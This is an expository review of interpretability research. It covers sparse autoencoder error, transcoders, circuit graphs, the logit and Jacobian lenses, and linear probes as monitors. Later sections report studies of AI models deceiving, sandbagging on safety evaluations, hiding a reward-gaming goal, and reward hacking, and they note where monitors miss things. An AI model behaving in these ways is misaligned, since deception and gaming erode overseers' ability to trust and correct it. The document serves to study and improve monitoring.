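The name suggests that $r$ contains features that the model stores in nonlinear codes, like the onion code in small GRUs. It need not. Suppose a model stores a feature along a direction, in a perfectly linear way, but the SAE's latent for it switches on only above 0.5:

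| Value of the feature | SAE's reconstruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The SAE's error rises and then drops to zero, so no linear function of the feature fits it, even though the feature itself is linear.

A nonlinear code can also end up in the linear error. This would happen if a model kept an onion code in a few dimensions that no latent covers, because a linear map could copy those dimensions. An SAE can even reconstruct a nonlinear code perfectly. In the BlueDot network, two latents pointing in opposite directions along the food axis could rebuild the activation's position on that axis. The country feature would then be present in how strongly either latent fires, but neither latent would represent it.

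Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as artificial activations, so that they knew every feature in them. They then added random noise either to these activations or to the SAE's second reconstruction of them. Their estimate of the error the SAE introduces correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the second reconstruction, but at only 0.14 with the noise added to the activations.

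Other tests suggest that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered linear features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues split one SAE's error into its linear and nonlinear parts and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable on an automatic test. These differences are small, so the nonlinear error may still include some linear features.

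### Covering a circle with straight directions

Curved features are one plausible source of reconstruction error. For example, an SAE might represent a circle of radius 1, such as a simplified version of the weekday circle, with latents that point to evenly spaced places on it. If the sparsity penalty limits the SAE to one active latent at a time, a point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest latent gets a reconstruction of length $\cos\varphi$, which leaves an error of length $\sin\varphi$.

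| Latents on the circle | Angle between neighbours | Largest error | Share of variance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.71 | 18% |
| 8 | 45° | 0.38 | 5% |
| 16 | 22.5° | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 11.25° | 0.10 | 0.3% |

The error disappears if two latents can fire together. With four latents, the point at 30° is 0.87 times the latent at 0° plus 0.5 times the latent at 90°. Three latents spaced 120° apart would be enough for the whole circle. But the sparsity penalty discourages latents from firing together, so the SAE may learn many latents and use them one at a time, as SAEs do with the weekday circle.

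When it does, the error is almost entirely nonlinear in Engels and colleagues' sense. As the activation moves around the circle, the error points to one side just before each latent's direction and to the other side just after. With eight latents, the best linear map predicts only 5% of the error's variance.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a curve or curved surface. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents serves as coordinates for every point. In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, with little overlap. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many latents partly overlap and no small group of them is sufficient.

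Researchers trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct concepts such as years, colours and temperatures. The reconstructions kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that each concept's shape occupies, an effect called dilution. Most SAEs had some latents for the last digit of a year, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work, shows one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat at opposite ends of one temperature curve. Someone who read the two labels separately would see two topics and miss the scale that connects them.

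So a person who inspects latents one by one can miss a curve that the SAE reconstructs well. Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover the curves by grouping latents whose firing patterns depend on one another, including latents that fire together less often than chance would predict. This method recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels, as well as a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific text that nobody had been looking for. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, which is how researchers had found the weekday circles, separated the concepts less well. Bhalla and colleagues regard their method as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

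### Storing features takes less room than reading them linearly

Even if every feature has its own direction, a model can store more features than a linear readout can recover. Garg and colleagues proved how large this gap is. Suppose a layer has $d$ dimensions and stores $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active on any input. Older results on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, show that an unrestricted decoder can recover all the features if $d$ is on the order of

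$$k \log\frac{m}{k}$$

If each feature must instead be readable by a weighted sum, to within a fixed error, Garg and colleagues proved that $d$ must be at least on the order of

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

and that $k^2 \log m$ is enough. In both cases the total number of features hardly matters, since $m$ appears only inside a logarithm. The number of features active at once matters much more. Doubling it roughly doubles the dimensions that an unrestricted decoder needs but almost quadruples the dimensions that linear readouts need.

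The square comes from interference between features. Up to $k$ active features can push a probe's reading the same way, so each contribution must be smaller than the permitted error divided by $k$. Fitting $m$ directions into a space so that no two overlap by more than $\mu$ takes about $(\log m)/\mu^2$ dimensions, and setting $\mu = 1/k$ gives $k^2 \log m$. Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a constant and an activation function such as a ReLU to each probe barely helps. This matters for SAEs because their encoders usually compute each latent this way.

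*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 920 dimensions for an unrestricted decoder and 20,000 for linear readouts. Many language models have residual streams of about 4,000 dimensions, between these two figures.

These bounds require every probe to work on every possible combination of features, which is more than most uses of probes need. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. If 100 features are active with a strength of 1, their contributions to an unrelated probe mostly cancel and typically total about 0.16. A probe that fires above 0.5 would then give a false alarm about 0.07% of the time. That rate is fine for monitoring a single feature, but reading all million features at once would produce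 about 700 false alarms per token alongside the 100 features that are really active. The gap is therefore a bigger problem for SAEs, which are meant to list every feature in an activation, than for a probe that detects only one.

### Is the one-step encoder to blame?

An SAE finds its latents' activities in a single step. Classical sparse coding, the older technique behind SAEs, instead searches for the best combination separately for each activation:

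$$\min_h \; \tfrac12\|x - Wh\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

The columns of $W$ are the dictionary's directions, and $h$ holds their activities. The search starts with every activity at zero, then repeatedly computes the part of the activation not yet explained, adjusts the activities, and sets small ones to zero. In the pentagon from the first section, a single active feature also gives a reading of 0.31 on each of its neighbours. The search can attribute the whole activation to the right feature, which leaves nothing to explain, so the neighbours' activities go to zero. A one-step encoder can learn a threshold that removes this interference, but the best threshold depends on which features usually occur together in its training data.

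Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested what happens when the combinations of features change. They generated artificial activations from known features and left certain pairs out of the training data. For instance, feature 1 might appear with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never 1 with 3. A classifier for feature 1 could do well on the training data by tracking feature 2, but it would fail when feature 1 appeared with feature 3.

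With the true dictionary, the iterative search supported about 97% accuracy on new combinations, even with 10,000 features. The SAEs did no better than linear probes on the raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is learning the dictionary, although they had expected it to be the encoder. When they kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the iterative search, recovery of the features hardly improved, because the SAE's directions were wrong.

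The iterative method has the same weakness when there are many features. With up to 500 features, it learned a good dictionary by itself and reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

Engels and colleagues found something similar in a real model. They kept the dictionaries of existing Gemma SAEs and replaced the encoders with a stronger search that used the same number of latents per token. Total unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed, so most of that error must come from the dictionary or the limit on active latents. A better encoder would also not help in the threshold example above if it had to leave out weak features to stay within the limit.

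The difference between methods on real text has so far been small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared them on eight text-classification datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 2B. Average accuracy was 95.8% for iterative sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes on raw activations and 94.6% for SAE latents. None of the datasets left out particular combinations of concepts, so the comparison does not show whether the failures seen in artificial data also occur in language models.

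### Transcoders can take another route

An SAE describes what an activation contains. To describe what an MLP layer computes, researchers train a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the layer's output from its input, and use its latents in place of the layer's neurons. But a transcoder can match the layer's outputs while computing them differently, just as two sorting programs can return the same list using different algorithms.

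Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note, shows this in a very small case. The layer to be copied returns the absolute value of each entry of its input, which takes two neurons per entry:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds these same neurons. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in its first three entries and 0 elsewhere, so that it made up about 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an additional latent that activated on this input and produced the whole output for it. The original layer has no such mechanism. The transcoder learns this shortcut because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for three.

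In a simplified version of the shortcut, a single latent, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, writes its value to all three outputs. On the repeated input it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If $x_1$ falls to 0.5, the real layer gives (0.5, 1, 1), but the latent gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A researcher who trusted the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input.

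Olah proposes also training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian (how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input). In the toy model, this removed the memorised latent, although some other latents remained slightly off. Olah also notes that an ordinary transcoder can diverge only to a limited extent from the real model, since it has to match the model again after every layer.

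Cross-layer transcoders have more room to depart from the model's own computation, because a latent that reads from one layer can write to the outputs of all later MLP layers. The post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* tests them on a hand-built network with two MLP layers. The first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and the second checks whether both are true. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any latents in the second layer. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer, skipping the intermediate step. Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, found the network's two-step method.

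The sparsity penalty encourages this because it grows with the length of the single vector formed by concatenating all the latent's output vectors. Writing equally strongly to four layers therefore incurs only twice the penalty of writing to one, so extending an early latent adds less penalty than using new latents in later layers.

The post also compares the two tools on a real model, Gemma 2 2B, completing the text of a common software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed general latents for lists of present-tense verbs combined with a memorised correction. Steering the verb latents changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder showed little except memorisation. The steering results suggest that the cross-layer account leaves out something the model uses, but they don't prove it wrong, because nobody knows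 the model's true method here.

### Error nodes in circuit graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to graph how Anthropic's models arrive at particular answers. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, about 235 of them active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller 18-layer model, the lowest error was 11.5%. When they replaced all the smaller model's MLP layers with the transcoder, its most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the model.

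To study a single prompt, researchers add the part of each MLP output that the reconstruction misses back in as a constant, so that the repaired model gives exactly the same output as the original. In the graph, these constants appear as error nodes, which have arrows leading out to latents and to the answer but none leading in. The graph therefore doesn't explain where the errors come from, even though they affect the result.

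The unexplained share of influence grows with each step along a path. If latents account for 80% of the input to each node, they account for 64% of the influence two steps back from the answer and 51% three steps back. In one example graph from Ameisen and colleagues, known sources supplied 80% of the input to the important nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the answer could be traced back to the words of the prompt. With separate transcoders for each layer, which produce longer paths, only 37% could be traced back.

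On unusual prompts, error nodes can make up most of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and the model refused. Latents related to refusal were active at the start of the reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unlike ordinary text, and the transcoder has been trained least on that kind of text.

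The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed. They show what information attention moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a latent that marks the correct option. It did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model did this through its attention pattern. This gap would remain even if the transcoder reproduced every MLP layer perfectly.

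Adding the errors back guarantees that the repaired model matches the real model's output on the original prompt, but the two may respond differently when latents are altered. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by comparing the effects of such changes in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short stretches of a computation than for long ones.

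### How much of the leftover affects behaviour?

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raises the model's loss, so the part the SAE leaves out must have some effect. Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors damage predictions more than random changes of the same size, which might mean that the errors contain something especially important. Engels and colleagues report that later studies instead compared SAE errors with changes of the same size in the direction from one real activation to another, and found the two about equally harmful.

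Unexplained variance is a poor measure of what a researcher has missed. *ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs that explain less of the variance than standard ones but preserve the model's predictions better when they replace activations at several layers at once. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs at one place in Gemma 3 1B on three simple tasks. It measured in two ways how badly the latents' effects explain the model's behaviour when several latents act together. Reconstruction error had little correlation with either measure (between −0.11 and 0.03), so SAEs with smaller errors were not noticeably better at explaining behaviour.

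None of these studies identifies a harmful behaviour that depends on the reconstruction error alone. The malware request comes closest to a safety-relevant case, but there the latents showed the refusal, though not its cause. A more direct test would be to remove only the error from a model's activations and see whether a behaviour such as refusing or deceiving changes more than the change in average loss would suggest.

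Whether the leftover matters for monitoring also depends on the monitor's input. A monitor that uses only an SAE's latents loses everything in $Bx + r$. The original activation still contains both parts, so a linear probe on it can find a feature along a direction that the SAE never learned, if there are labelled examples.

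## Function vectors and the Jacobian lens: processing that vocabulary readouts do not show

Researchers can also read an activation without labels or a trained dictionary, by borrowing the model's own vocabulary. The simplest way to do this is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ after some layer $\ell$, skips the remaining layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ as if the stream were finished:

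$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The logit lens ranks every word in the vocabulary. Before the softmax, each word's score is a weighted sum of the entries in the normalised residual stream, so the lens is a large set of linear readouts that need no extra training. At the last layer it gives the model's prediction. At earlier layers it can miss information held along directions that the unembedding does not use, even if an ordinary linear probe could read it.

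### Steering toward answers that the lens does not show

A function vector makes a model perform a task without being told what the task is. To make one for antonyms, a researcher runs the model on prompts that contain worked examples ("hot: cold, tall: short, big:") and on prompts that contain none. The function vector is the difference between the average activations at the last token:

$$v = \text{mean}(h_{\text{with examples}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{without}})$$

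Adding a multiple of $v$ to the stream on a new prompt without examples often makes the model answer with the antonym.

Nadaf (2026) expected function vectors to fail wherever the logit lens did not show the right answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* covers 12 tasks, such as naming capitals, past tenses and first letters, in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight phrasings, and each function vector came from 15 prompts with examples and 15 without. Steering counted as working if the model's average accuracy exceeded 10% at the best layer and strength. The lens counted as working if the answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at its best layer.

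| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find it | 10 | 1 |

The two methods agreed in 59 of the 72 combinations of task and model, but most of the other 13 contradicted the prediction. In the base Llama model, steering produced the right capital up to 88% of the time, while the lens's accuracy never exceeded 5.6%. On the first-letter task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the corresponding figures were 96% and 4.7%.

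A function vector for capitals has to work for both France and Japan, so it cannot contain the answer. When Nadaf applied the lens to the vectors, the top tokens were mostly fragments like "deo" and "aber", even for tasks with over 90% accuracy. The vectors also worked best in early layers (around layer 6 of 32 on average for capitals in the base Llama), whereas answers readable with the lens usually appeared after layer 20. Nadaf concludes that a function vector acts as an instruction that later layers carry out.

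The gap between steering and the lens is harder to interpret than it first appears, because Nadaf measured the lens on the model without the function vector. The lens's best reading for capitals in the base Llama came from the last layer, where the lens gives the model's own prediction. The unsteered model therefore rarely had the right capital among its ten most likely next tokens, so there may have been no answer for the lens to show.

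Nadaf also applied the lens after steering. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, it found an object's colour 91.8% of the time, up from 1.2%. In the base Llama, it still found capitals at most 7.8% of the time. The scoring may explain part of this low rate. Steering succeeded if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, but the lens succeeded only if it found the capital's first token as the next token.

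### What a nonlinear decoder recovered

To see whether the answers were present in another form, Nadaf trained an MLP probe with 1,024 hidden neurons on the unsteered activations and tested it on words it had not seen. A second probe learned the same task with shuffled labels, as in the control tasks described earlier. The first had to beat the second by at least five percentage points. These are the ten cases in which steering worked and the lens did not, with "tuned" short for instruction-tuned:

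| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP probe | Shuffled labels | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base, capital | 5.6% | 39.6% | 12.5% | yes |
| Llama base, category | 2.3% | 44.1% | 18.4% | yes |
| Llama tuned, first letter | 4.7% | 49.3% | 30.9% | yes |
| Gemma tuned, first letter | 8.1% | 91.2% | 34.6% | yes |
| Mistral tuned, capital | 5.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% | yes |
| Llama base, first letter | 0.0% | 33.1% | 30.9% | no |
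| Llama base, object colour | 2.4% | 82.4% | 88.2% | no |
| Gemma tuned, object colour | 5.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | no |
| Mistral tuned, object colour | 7.1% | 88.2% | 98.5% | no |
| Mistral tuned, synonym | 9.1% | 4.9% | 4.2% | no |

On object colours, the probe scored 0.82 to 0.88 across all six models, but the control, a probe with shuffled labels, scored 0.88 to 0.99. Without the control, the probe's high scores could have been mistaken for success. There were only about eight colours and the score allowed ten guesses, so a probe could score well by listing nearly every colour, regardless of the object.

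For the same reason, the test was unlikely to detect colour information even if it was there, and object colour makes up three of the five unrecovered cases. The failure on synonyms is also weak evidence. The probe's output could be any word in the vocabulary, but it was trained on fewer than 80 words per task, so it had little chance of producing an answer that was not in its training data. For plurals in the base Gemma model, the logit lens found 80% of the answers and the MLP probe found none.

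Nadaf takes the five recovered cases as evidence of nonlinear encoding. But an MLP probe can also read an ordinary direction that the unembedding ignores, and Nadaf did not train a linear probe to rule this out. The only other decoder was a simplified version of the tuned lens, a method that trains a correction for each layer before applying the unembedding. This version could rescale and shift each entry of the residual stream but not combine entries. It closed one of 14 gaps, by a slightly different count. The test sets were also small, with 80 to 150 prompts that repeated each word in eight phrasings. The study is therefore good evidence against relying on vocabulary readouts to detect steering, but it does not establish that linear probes would miss it. Steering directly increases the activation's component along the function vector, so anyone who had that vector could look for this component.

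### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrected the logit lens for the layers that it skips. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, starts from how a small change to the stream at token $t$ in layer $\ell$ affects the final layer's stream at that token and each later token $t'$. It averages this effect over positions and over 1,000 ordinary texts:

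$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The average Jacobian $J_\ell$ is a single matrix per layer, so the Jacobian lens is also a linear readout, apart from the normalisation. It ranks words by how strongly the activation would push the model toward writing them, now or later, in a typical context. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

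The J-lens averages effects across contexts, which keeps those that are similar and loses those that cancel. Suppose later layers compute the XOR of two bits as $a + b - 2ab$ and use it to raise the score of some word. The derivative of this value with respect to $a$ is $1 - 2b$, which is $+1$ when $b$ is 0 and $-1$ when $b$ is 1. If $b$ is 1 in half the contexts, the average effect is zero. The J-lens would show no link between $a$ and the word, even though $a$ affects the word's score in every context.

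Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared three lenses on questions with a known intermediate step, such as one where the model must identify Mars to reach the answer "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in earlier layers. A full tuned lens, trained to match the model's final prediction, showed "red" from early layers and mostly hid the steps before it. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token but the best at revealing intermediate steps in all six sets of test prompts.

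### Report, control and silent reasoning

To test whether the model's reports depend on what the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the activation's components along the lens directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

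This result is partly built into the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on words. So Gurnee and colleagues also obtained a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts like "Tell me about rugby". They split each vector into a part that a few lens directions can rebuild and a remainder, then rescaled both to the same size. The lens part held 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping that part between concepts put the new item among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 5% of the time, and never when they prevented the lens components from changing in response.

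The model can also hold something in this form on request. In one experiment, it was told to work out $3^2 - 2$ while it copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither number appeared in the text. The model's control was imperfect, because telling it not to think about a topic had little effect compared with merely mentioning the topic. Telling it that the topic was irrelevant did make the topic's name less common in the readout.

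Gurnee and colleagues tested silent reasoning with questions such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The J-lens showed "spider", which the model never wrote. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the answer that fits the new intermediate step 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answers, which is evidence that the "spider" direction did not simply contain some of the "8" direction.

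They repeated the comparison between the two parts using probe directions for the intermediate step. The lens part redirected the answer in 61% of trials and the remainder in 28%. When they held the relevant lens components fixed, the remainder redirected the answer in 6% of trials, so most of its effect had evidently also passed through the readable part.

### How much of the activation is readable?

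The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens directions together can reconstruct almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only what a few directions, usually 25 or fewer, can reconstruct with positive weights. They call the set of such activations the J-space. The J-space part of the activations explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions would explain, and the amount varied by layer.

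The J-space has a large influence for its size because later layers respond to it strongly. In the middle of the network, the next MLP layer amplified lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, while typical output directions of single neurons were amplified no more than random ones. At most about 15% of the SAE latents in any layer lay in the J-space, not counting those that only help produce the next token. The rest mostly tracked syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

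### What the model can do without it

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token over a range of middle layers, sparing any word that the model was about to write. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero when they did this over the widest range. Some of the other tasks hardly changed, while the rest suffered badly:

| Little or no loss | Fell well below the unmodified Haiku 4.5 |
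|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions with open answers |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising a passage |
| Classifying sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a Caesar cipher, writing a sonnet |

Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive. That is too broad given the trivia result, and the surviving ability may be recognising a fact among given options rather than producing it. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have had to hold internally.

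The tasks the model could still do are evidence of processing outside the readable part, but this evidence is limited because removing ten directions leaves weaker ones in place. More targeted experiments support the same conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text.

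In another experiment, the model had to continue a text whose lines all broke at about the same width. It wrapped its own lines correctly, so it must have tracked their length, but the J-lens showed no numbers. Replacing any count in the forties with one in the sixties did not change where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line instead, numbers appeared in the readout, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model used line length in both tasks, but represented it in a form the lens could read only in the second.

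A linear probe can read information that lies outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues built linear probes for properties such as verb tense and removed the part of each probe that lay in the J-space. A sentence in the past tense still raised the tense probe's output by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A researcher who knew to look for tense could therefore find it with a probe, but would miss it by relying on the J-lens's list of words.

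### Objections and replies

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it misses or breaks up concepts that take several tokens. For example, "blackmail" appeared only as "black". Swaps between small numbers never changed the answer at normal strength, perhaps because the model calculates with numbers in a different form from its number words. Gurnee and colleagues built a variant, the template lens, from the average activation just before a word would naturally appear. It worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse as words got longer. But the template lens needs a word list in advance and, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the final answer too early.

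The J-lens also shows words without the relations between them. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show which belongs to which. In roughly the first third of the network, the lens shows almost nothing. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the lens fails there or those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words.

The study takes its name from global workspace theory, which explains conscious access as the brain sharing a small selection of information among many specialised processes. The study takes no position on whether models have experiences. In the invited *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) found many parallels with the brain but questioned how far they go. The first draft of the study had not shown that information enters the J-space abruptly, as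 the theory requires. Its estimate of 25 active items was well above the three or four usually given for human working memory. The brain also sustains its workspace through loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass.

Gurnee and colleagues added experiments in response. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. Activations in early layers changed smoothly with the mixture, but from about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other. The whole activation switched almost as abruptly as its J-space part, so the result is evidence about the middle layers more than about the J-space in particular. To test capacity, they gave the model lists of unrelated words and found only about six in the readout at a time, or one or two in a single layer. On loops, they reply that a network without loops can imitate a looping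 one for as many steps as it has layers. The commentaries also include Neel Nanda's independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model.

The J-space may be merely a by-product of training on next words. Because a model must turn every computation into a word, storing intermediate results in a word-like form is useful, and a lens made of word directions will find them. Gurnee and colleagues largely accept this account of the J-space's origin. They found it in a base model trained only to predict text, and they suggest that models able to generate images might develop a visual counterpart. But this origin doesn't make the swaps any less effective, and it doesn't explain why the model wraps lines using a count that never appears as a number word. Next-word training evidently also produces processing that does not pass through word-like directions.

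The second kind is the concern for safety. The J-lens did detect a hidden goal in a model that researchers had trained to get high scores from a biased scoring system while concealing this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither word. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim every harmful plan must pass through the J-space. A behaviour might run without it if training had reinforced that behaviour often enough, as line wrapping does.

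### A cleaner lens

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, and some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly serve to discard groups that give poor readouts. It also computes the Jacobians differently, using a method from an earlier variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious words.

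Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than either predecessor, though they present the work as preliminary. The groups are combined before the lens is used, so the result is still one linear map per layer. This map can give each word a better direction, but that direction is the same in every context. A fixed direction is not enough to read a code whose meaning depends on another feature, like the XOR above.

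## Monitors for deception and harm: does a linear probe miss anything that matters?

Linear probes work best when developers have labelled examples, which they can usually collect for deception and harmful requests. In most published tests, linear probes detect these properties well. Methods that do more computation have improved on them mainly by using more of the tokens or needing fewer labels, and there is little evidence that they find information a weighted sum of activations would miss. Most of the known failures come from the examples researchers used to train and test the probes.

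### How well linear probes detect deception and harm

The best-known test on deception is *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in February 2025. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using simple datasets. In one, the model was instructed to be honest or deceptive, and in another it responded to short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic situations, such as when the model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation.

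Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the probes reached 0.96 to 0.999. A probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat. The researchers still judged this too weak for a robust defence.

A 1% false-alarm rate is high for a monitor that runs on every response. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses would include 100 deceptive ones. A probe with these error rates would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. The false-alarm rate was also measured on ordinary chat that had nothing to do with deception. Honest answers about fraud or secrets are probably harder to classify, just as the probes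 for harmful requests in the first section did poorly on benign prompts that sounded harmful.

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tried to detect harassment and violence in 2,610 passages labelled by experts. They trained linear probes on the activations of a version of GPT-4o, usually at the last token and three quarters of the way through the model. Their baseline was to prompt the model with a question about whether the passage contained violence and compare its scores for "Yes" and "No". With enough labelled passages, the probes could beat this baseline. But the harassment test had only 373 passages without harassment, so a 1% false-alarm rate would be about four passages. A test of this size can rank methods but cannot measure the very low error rates required for monitoring millions of conversations.

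Tillman and Mossing also trained probes to detect wrong answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be difficult for GPT-4o. On this dataset, every kind of probe did much better than asking the model. The probes may have picked up an internal signal that an answer was wrong, but they could also have scored well by detecting only how obscure the question was. This is possible because the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions for which all five were right or all five were wrong.

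Researchers now commonly use probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark, for the open models Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The researchers found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial code examples. They checked what the direction represents by finding the web texts with the largest components along it. One was about computers that manufacturers design to do well on speed tests and not in normal use, and another was about a map-making program that used an imperceptible signal to hide information it would need later.

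Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes catch cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. If so, a linear probe trained on crude examples can detect a fairly abstract form of misbehaviour. But a behaviour that occurs in at least half of all runs is much easier to monitor for than one that occurs once in 10,000.

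### Where stronger readers gain

Tillman and Mossing compared the plain probe with two more elaborate methods. In prompted probing, the passage goes into a new prompt that ends with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?", and the probe reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. The probe is still linear, and the additional computation happens in the model's layers during a second pass, which takes more compute than reading activations the model has already produced.

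Prompted probing did better than the plain probe on all the tasks, but the gap narrowed when there were plenty of labels. The question apparently makes the model collect the relevant evidence at one token, where the probe needs fewer examples to find it. The model's nonlinear layers may also compute something new in response to the question, and this comparison cannot show how much each effect contributes.

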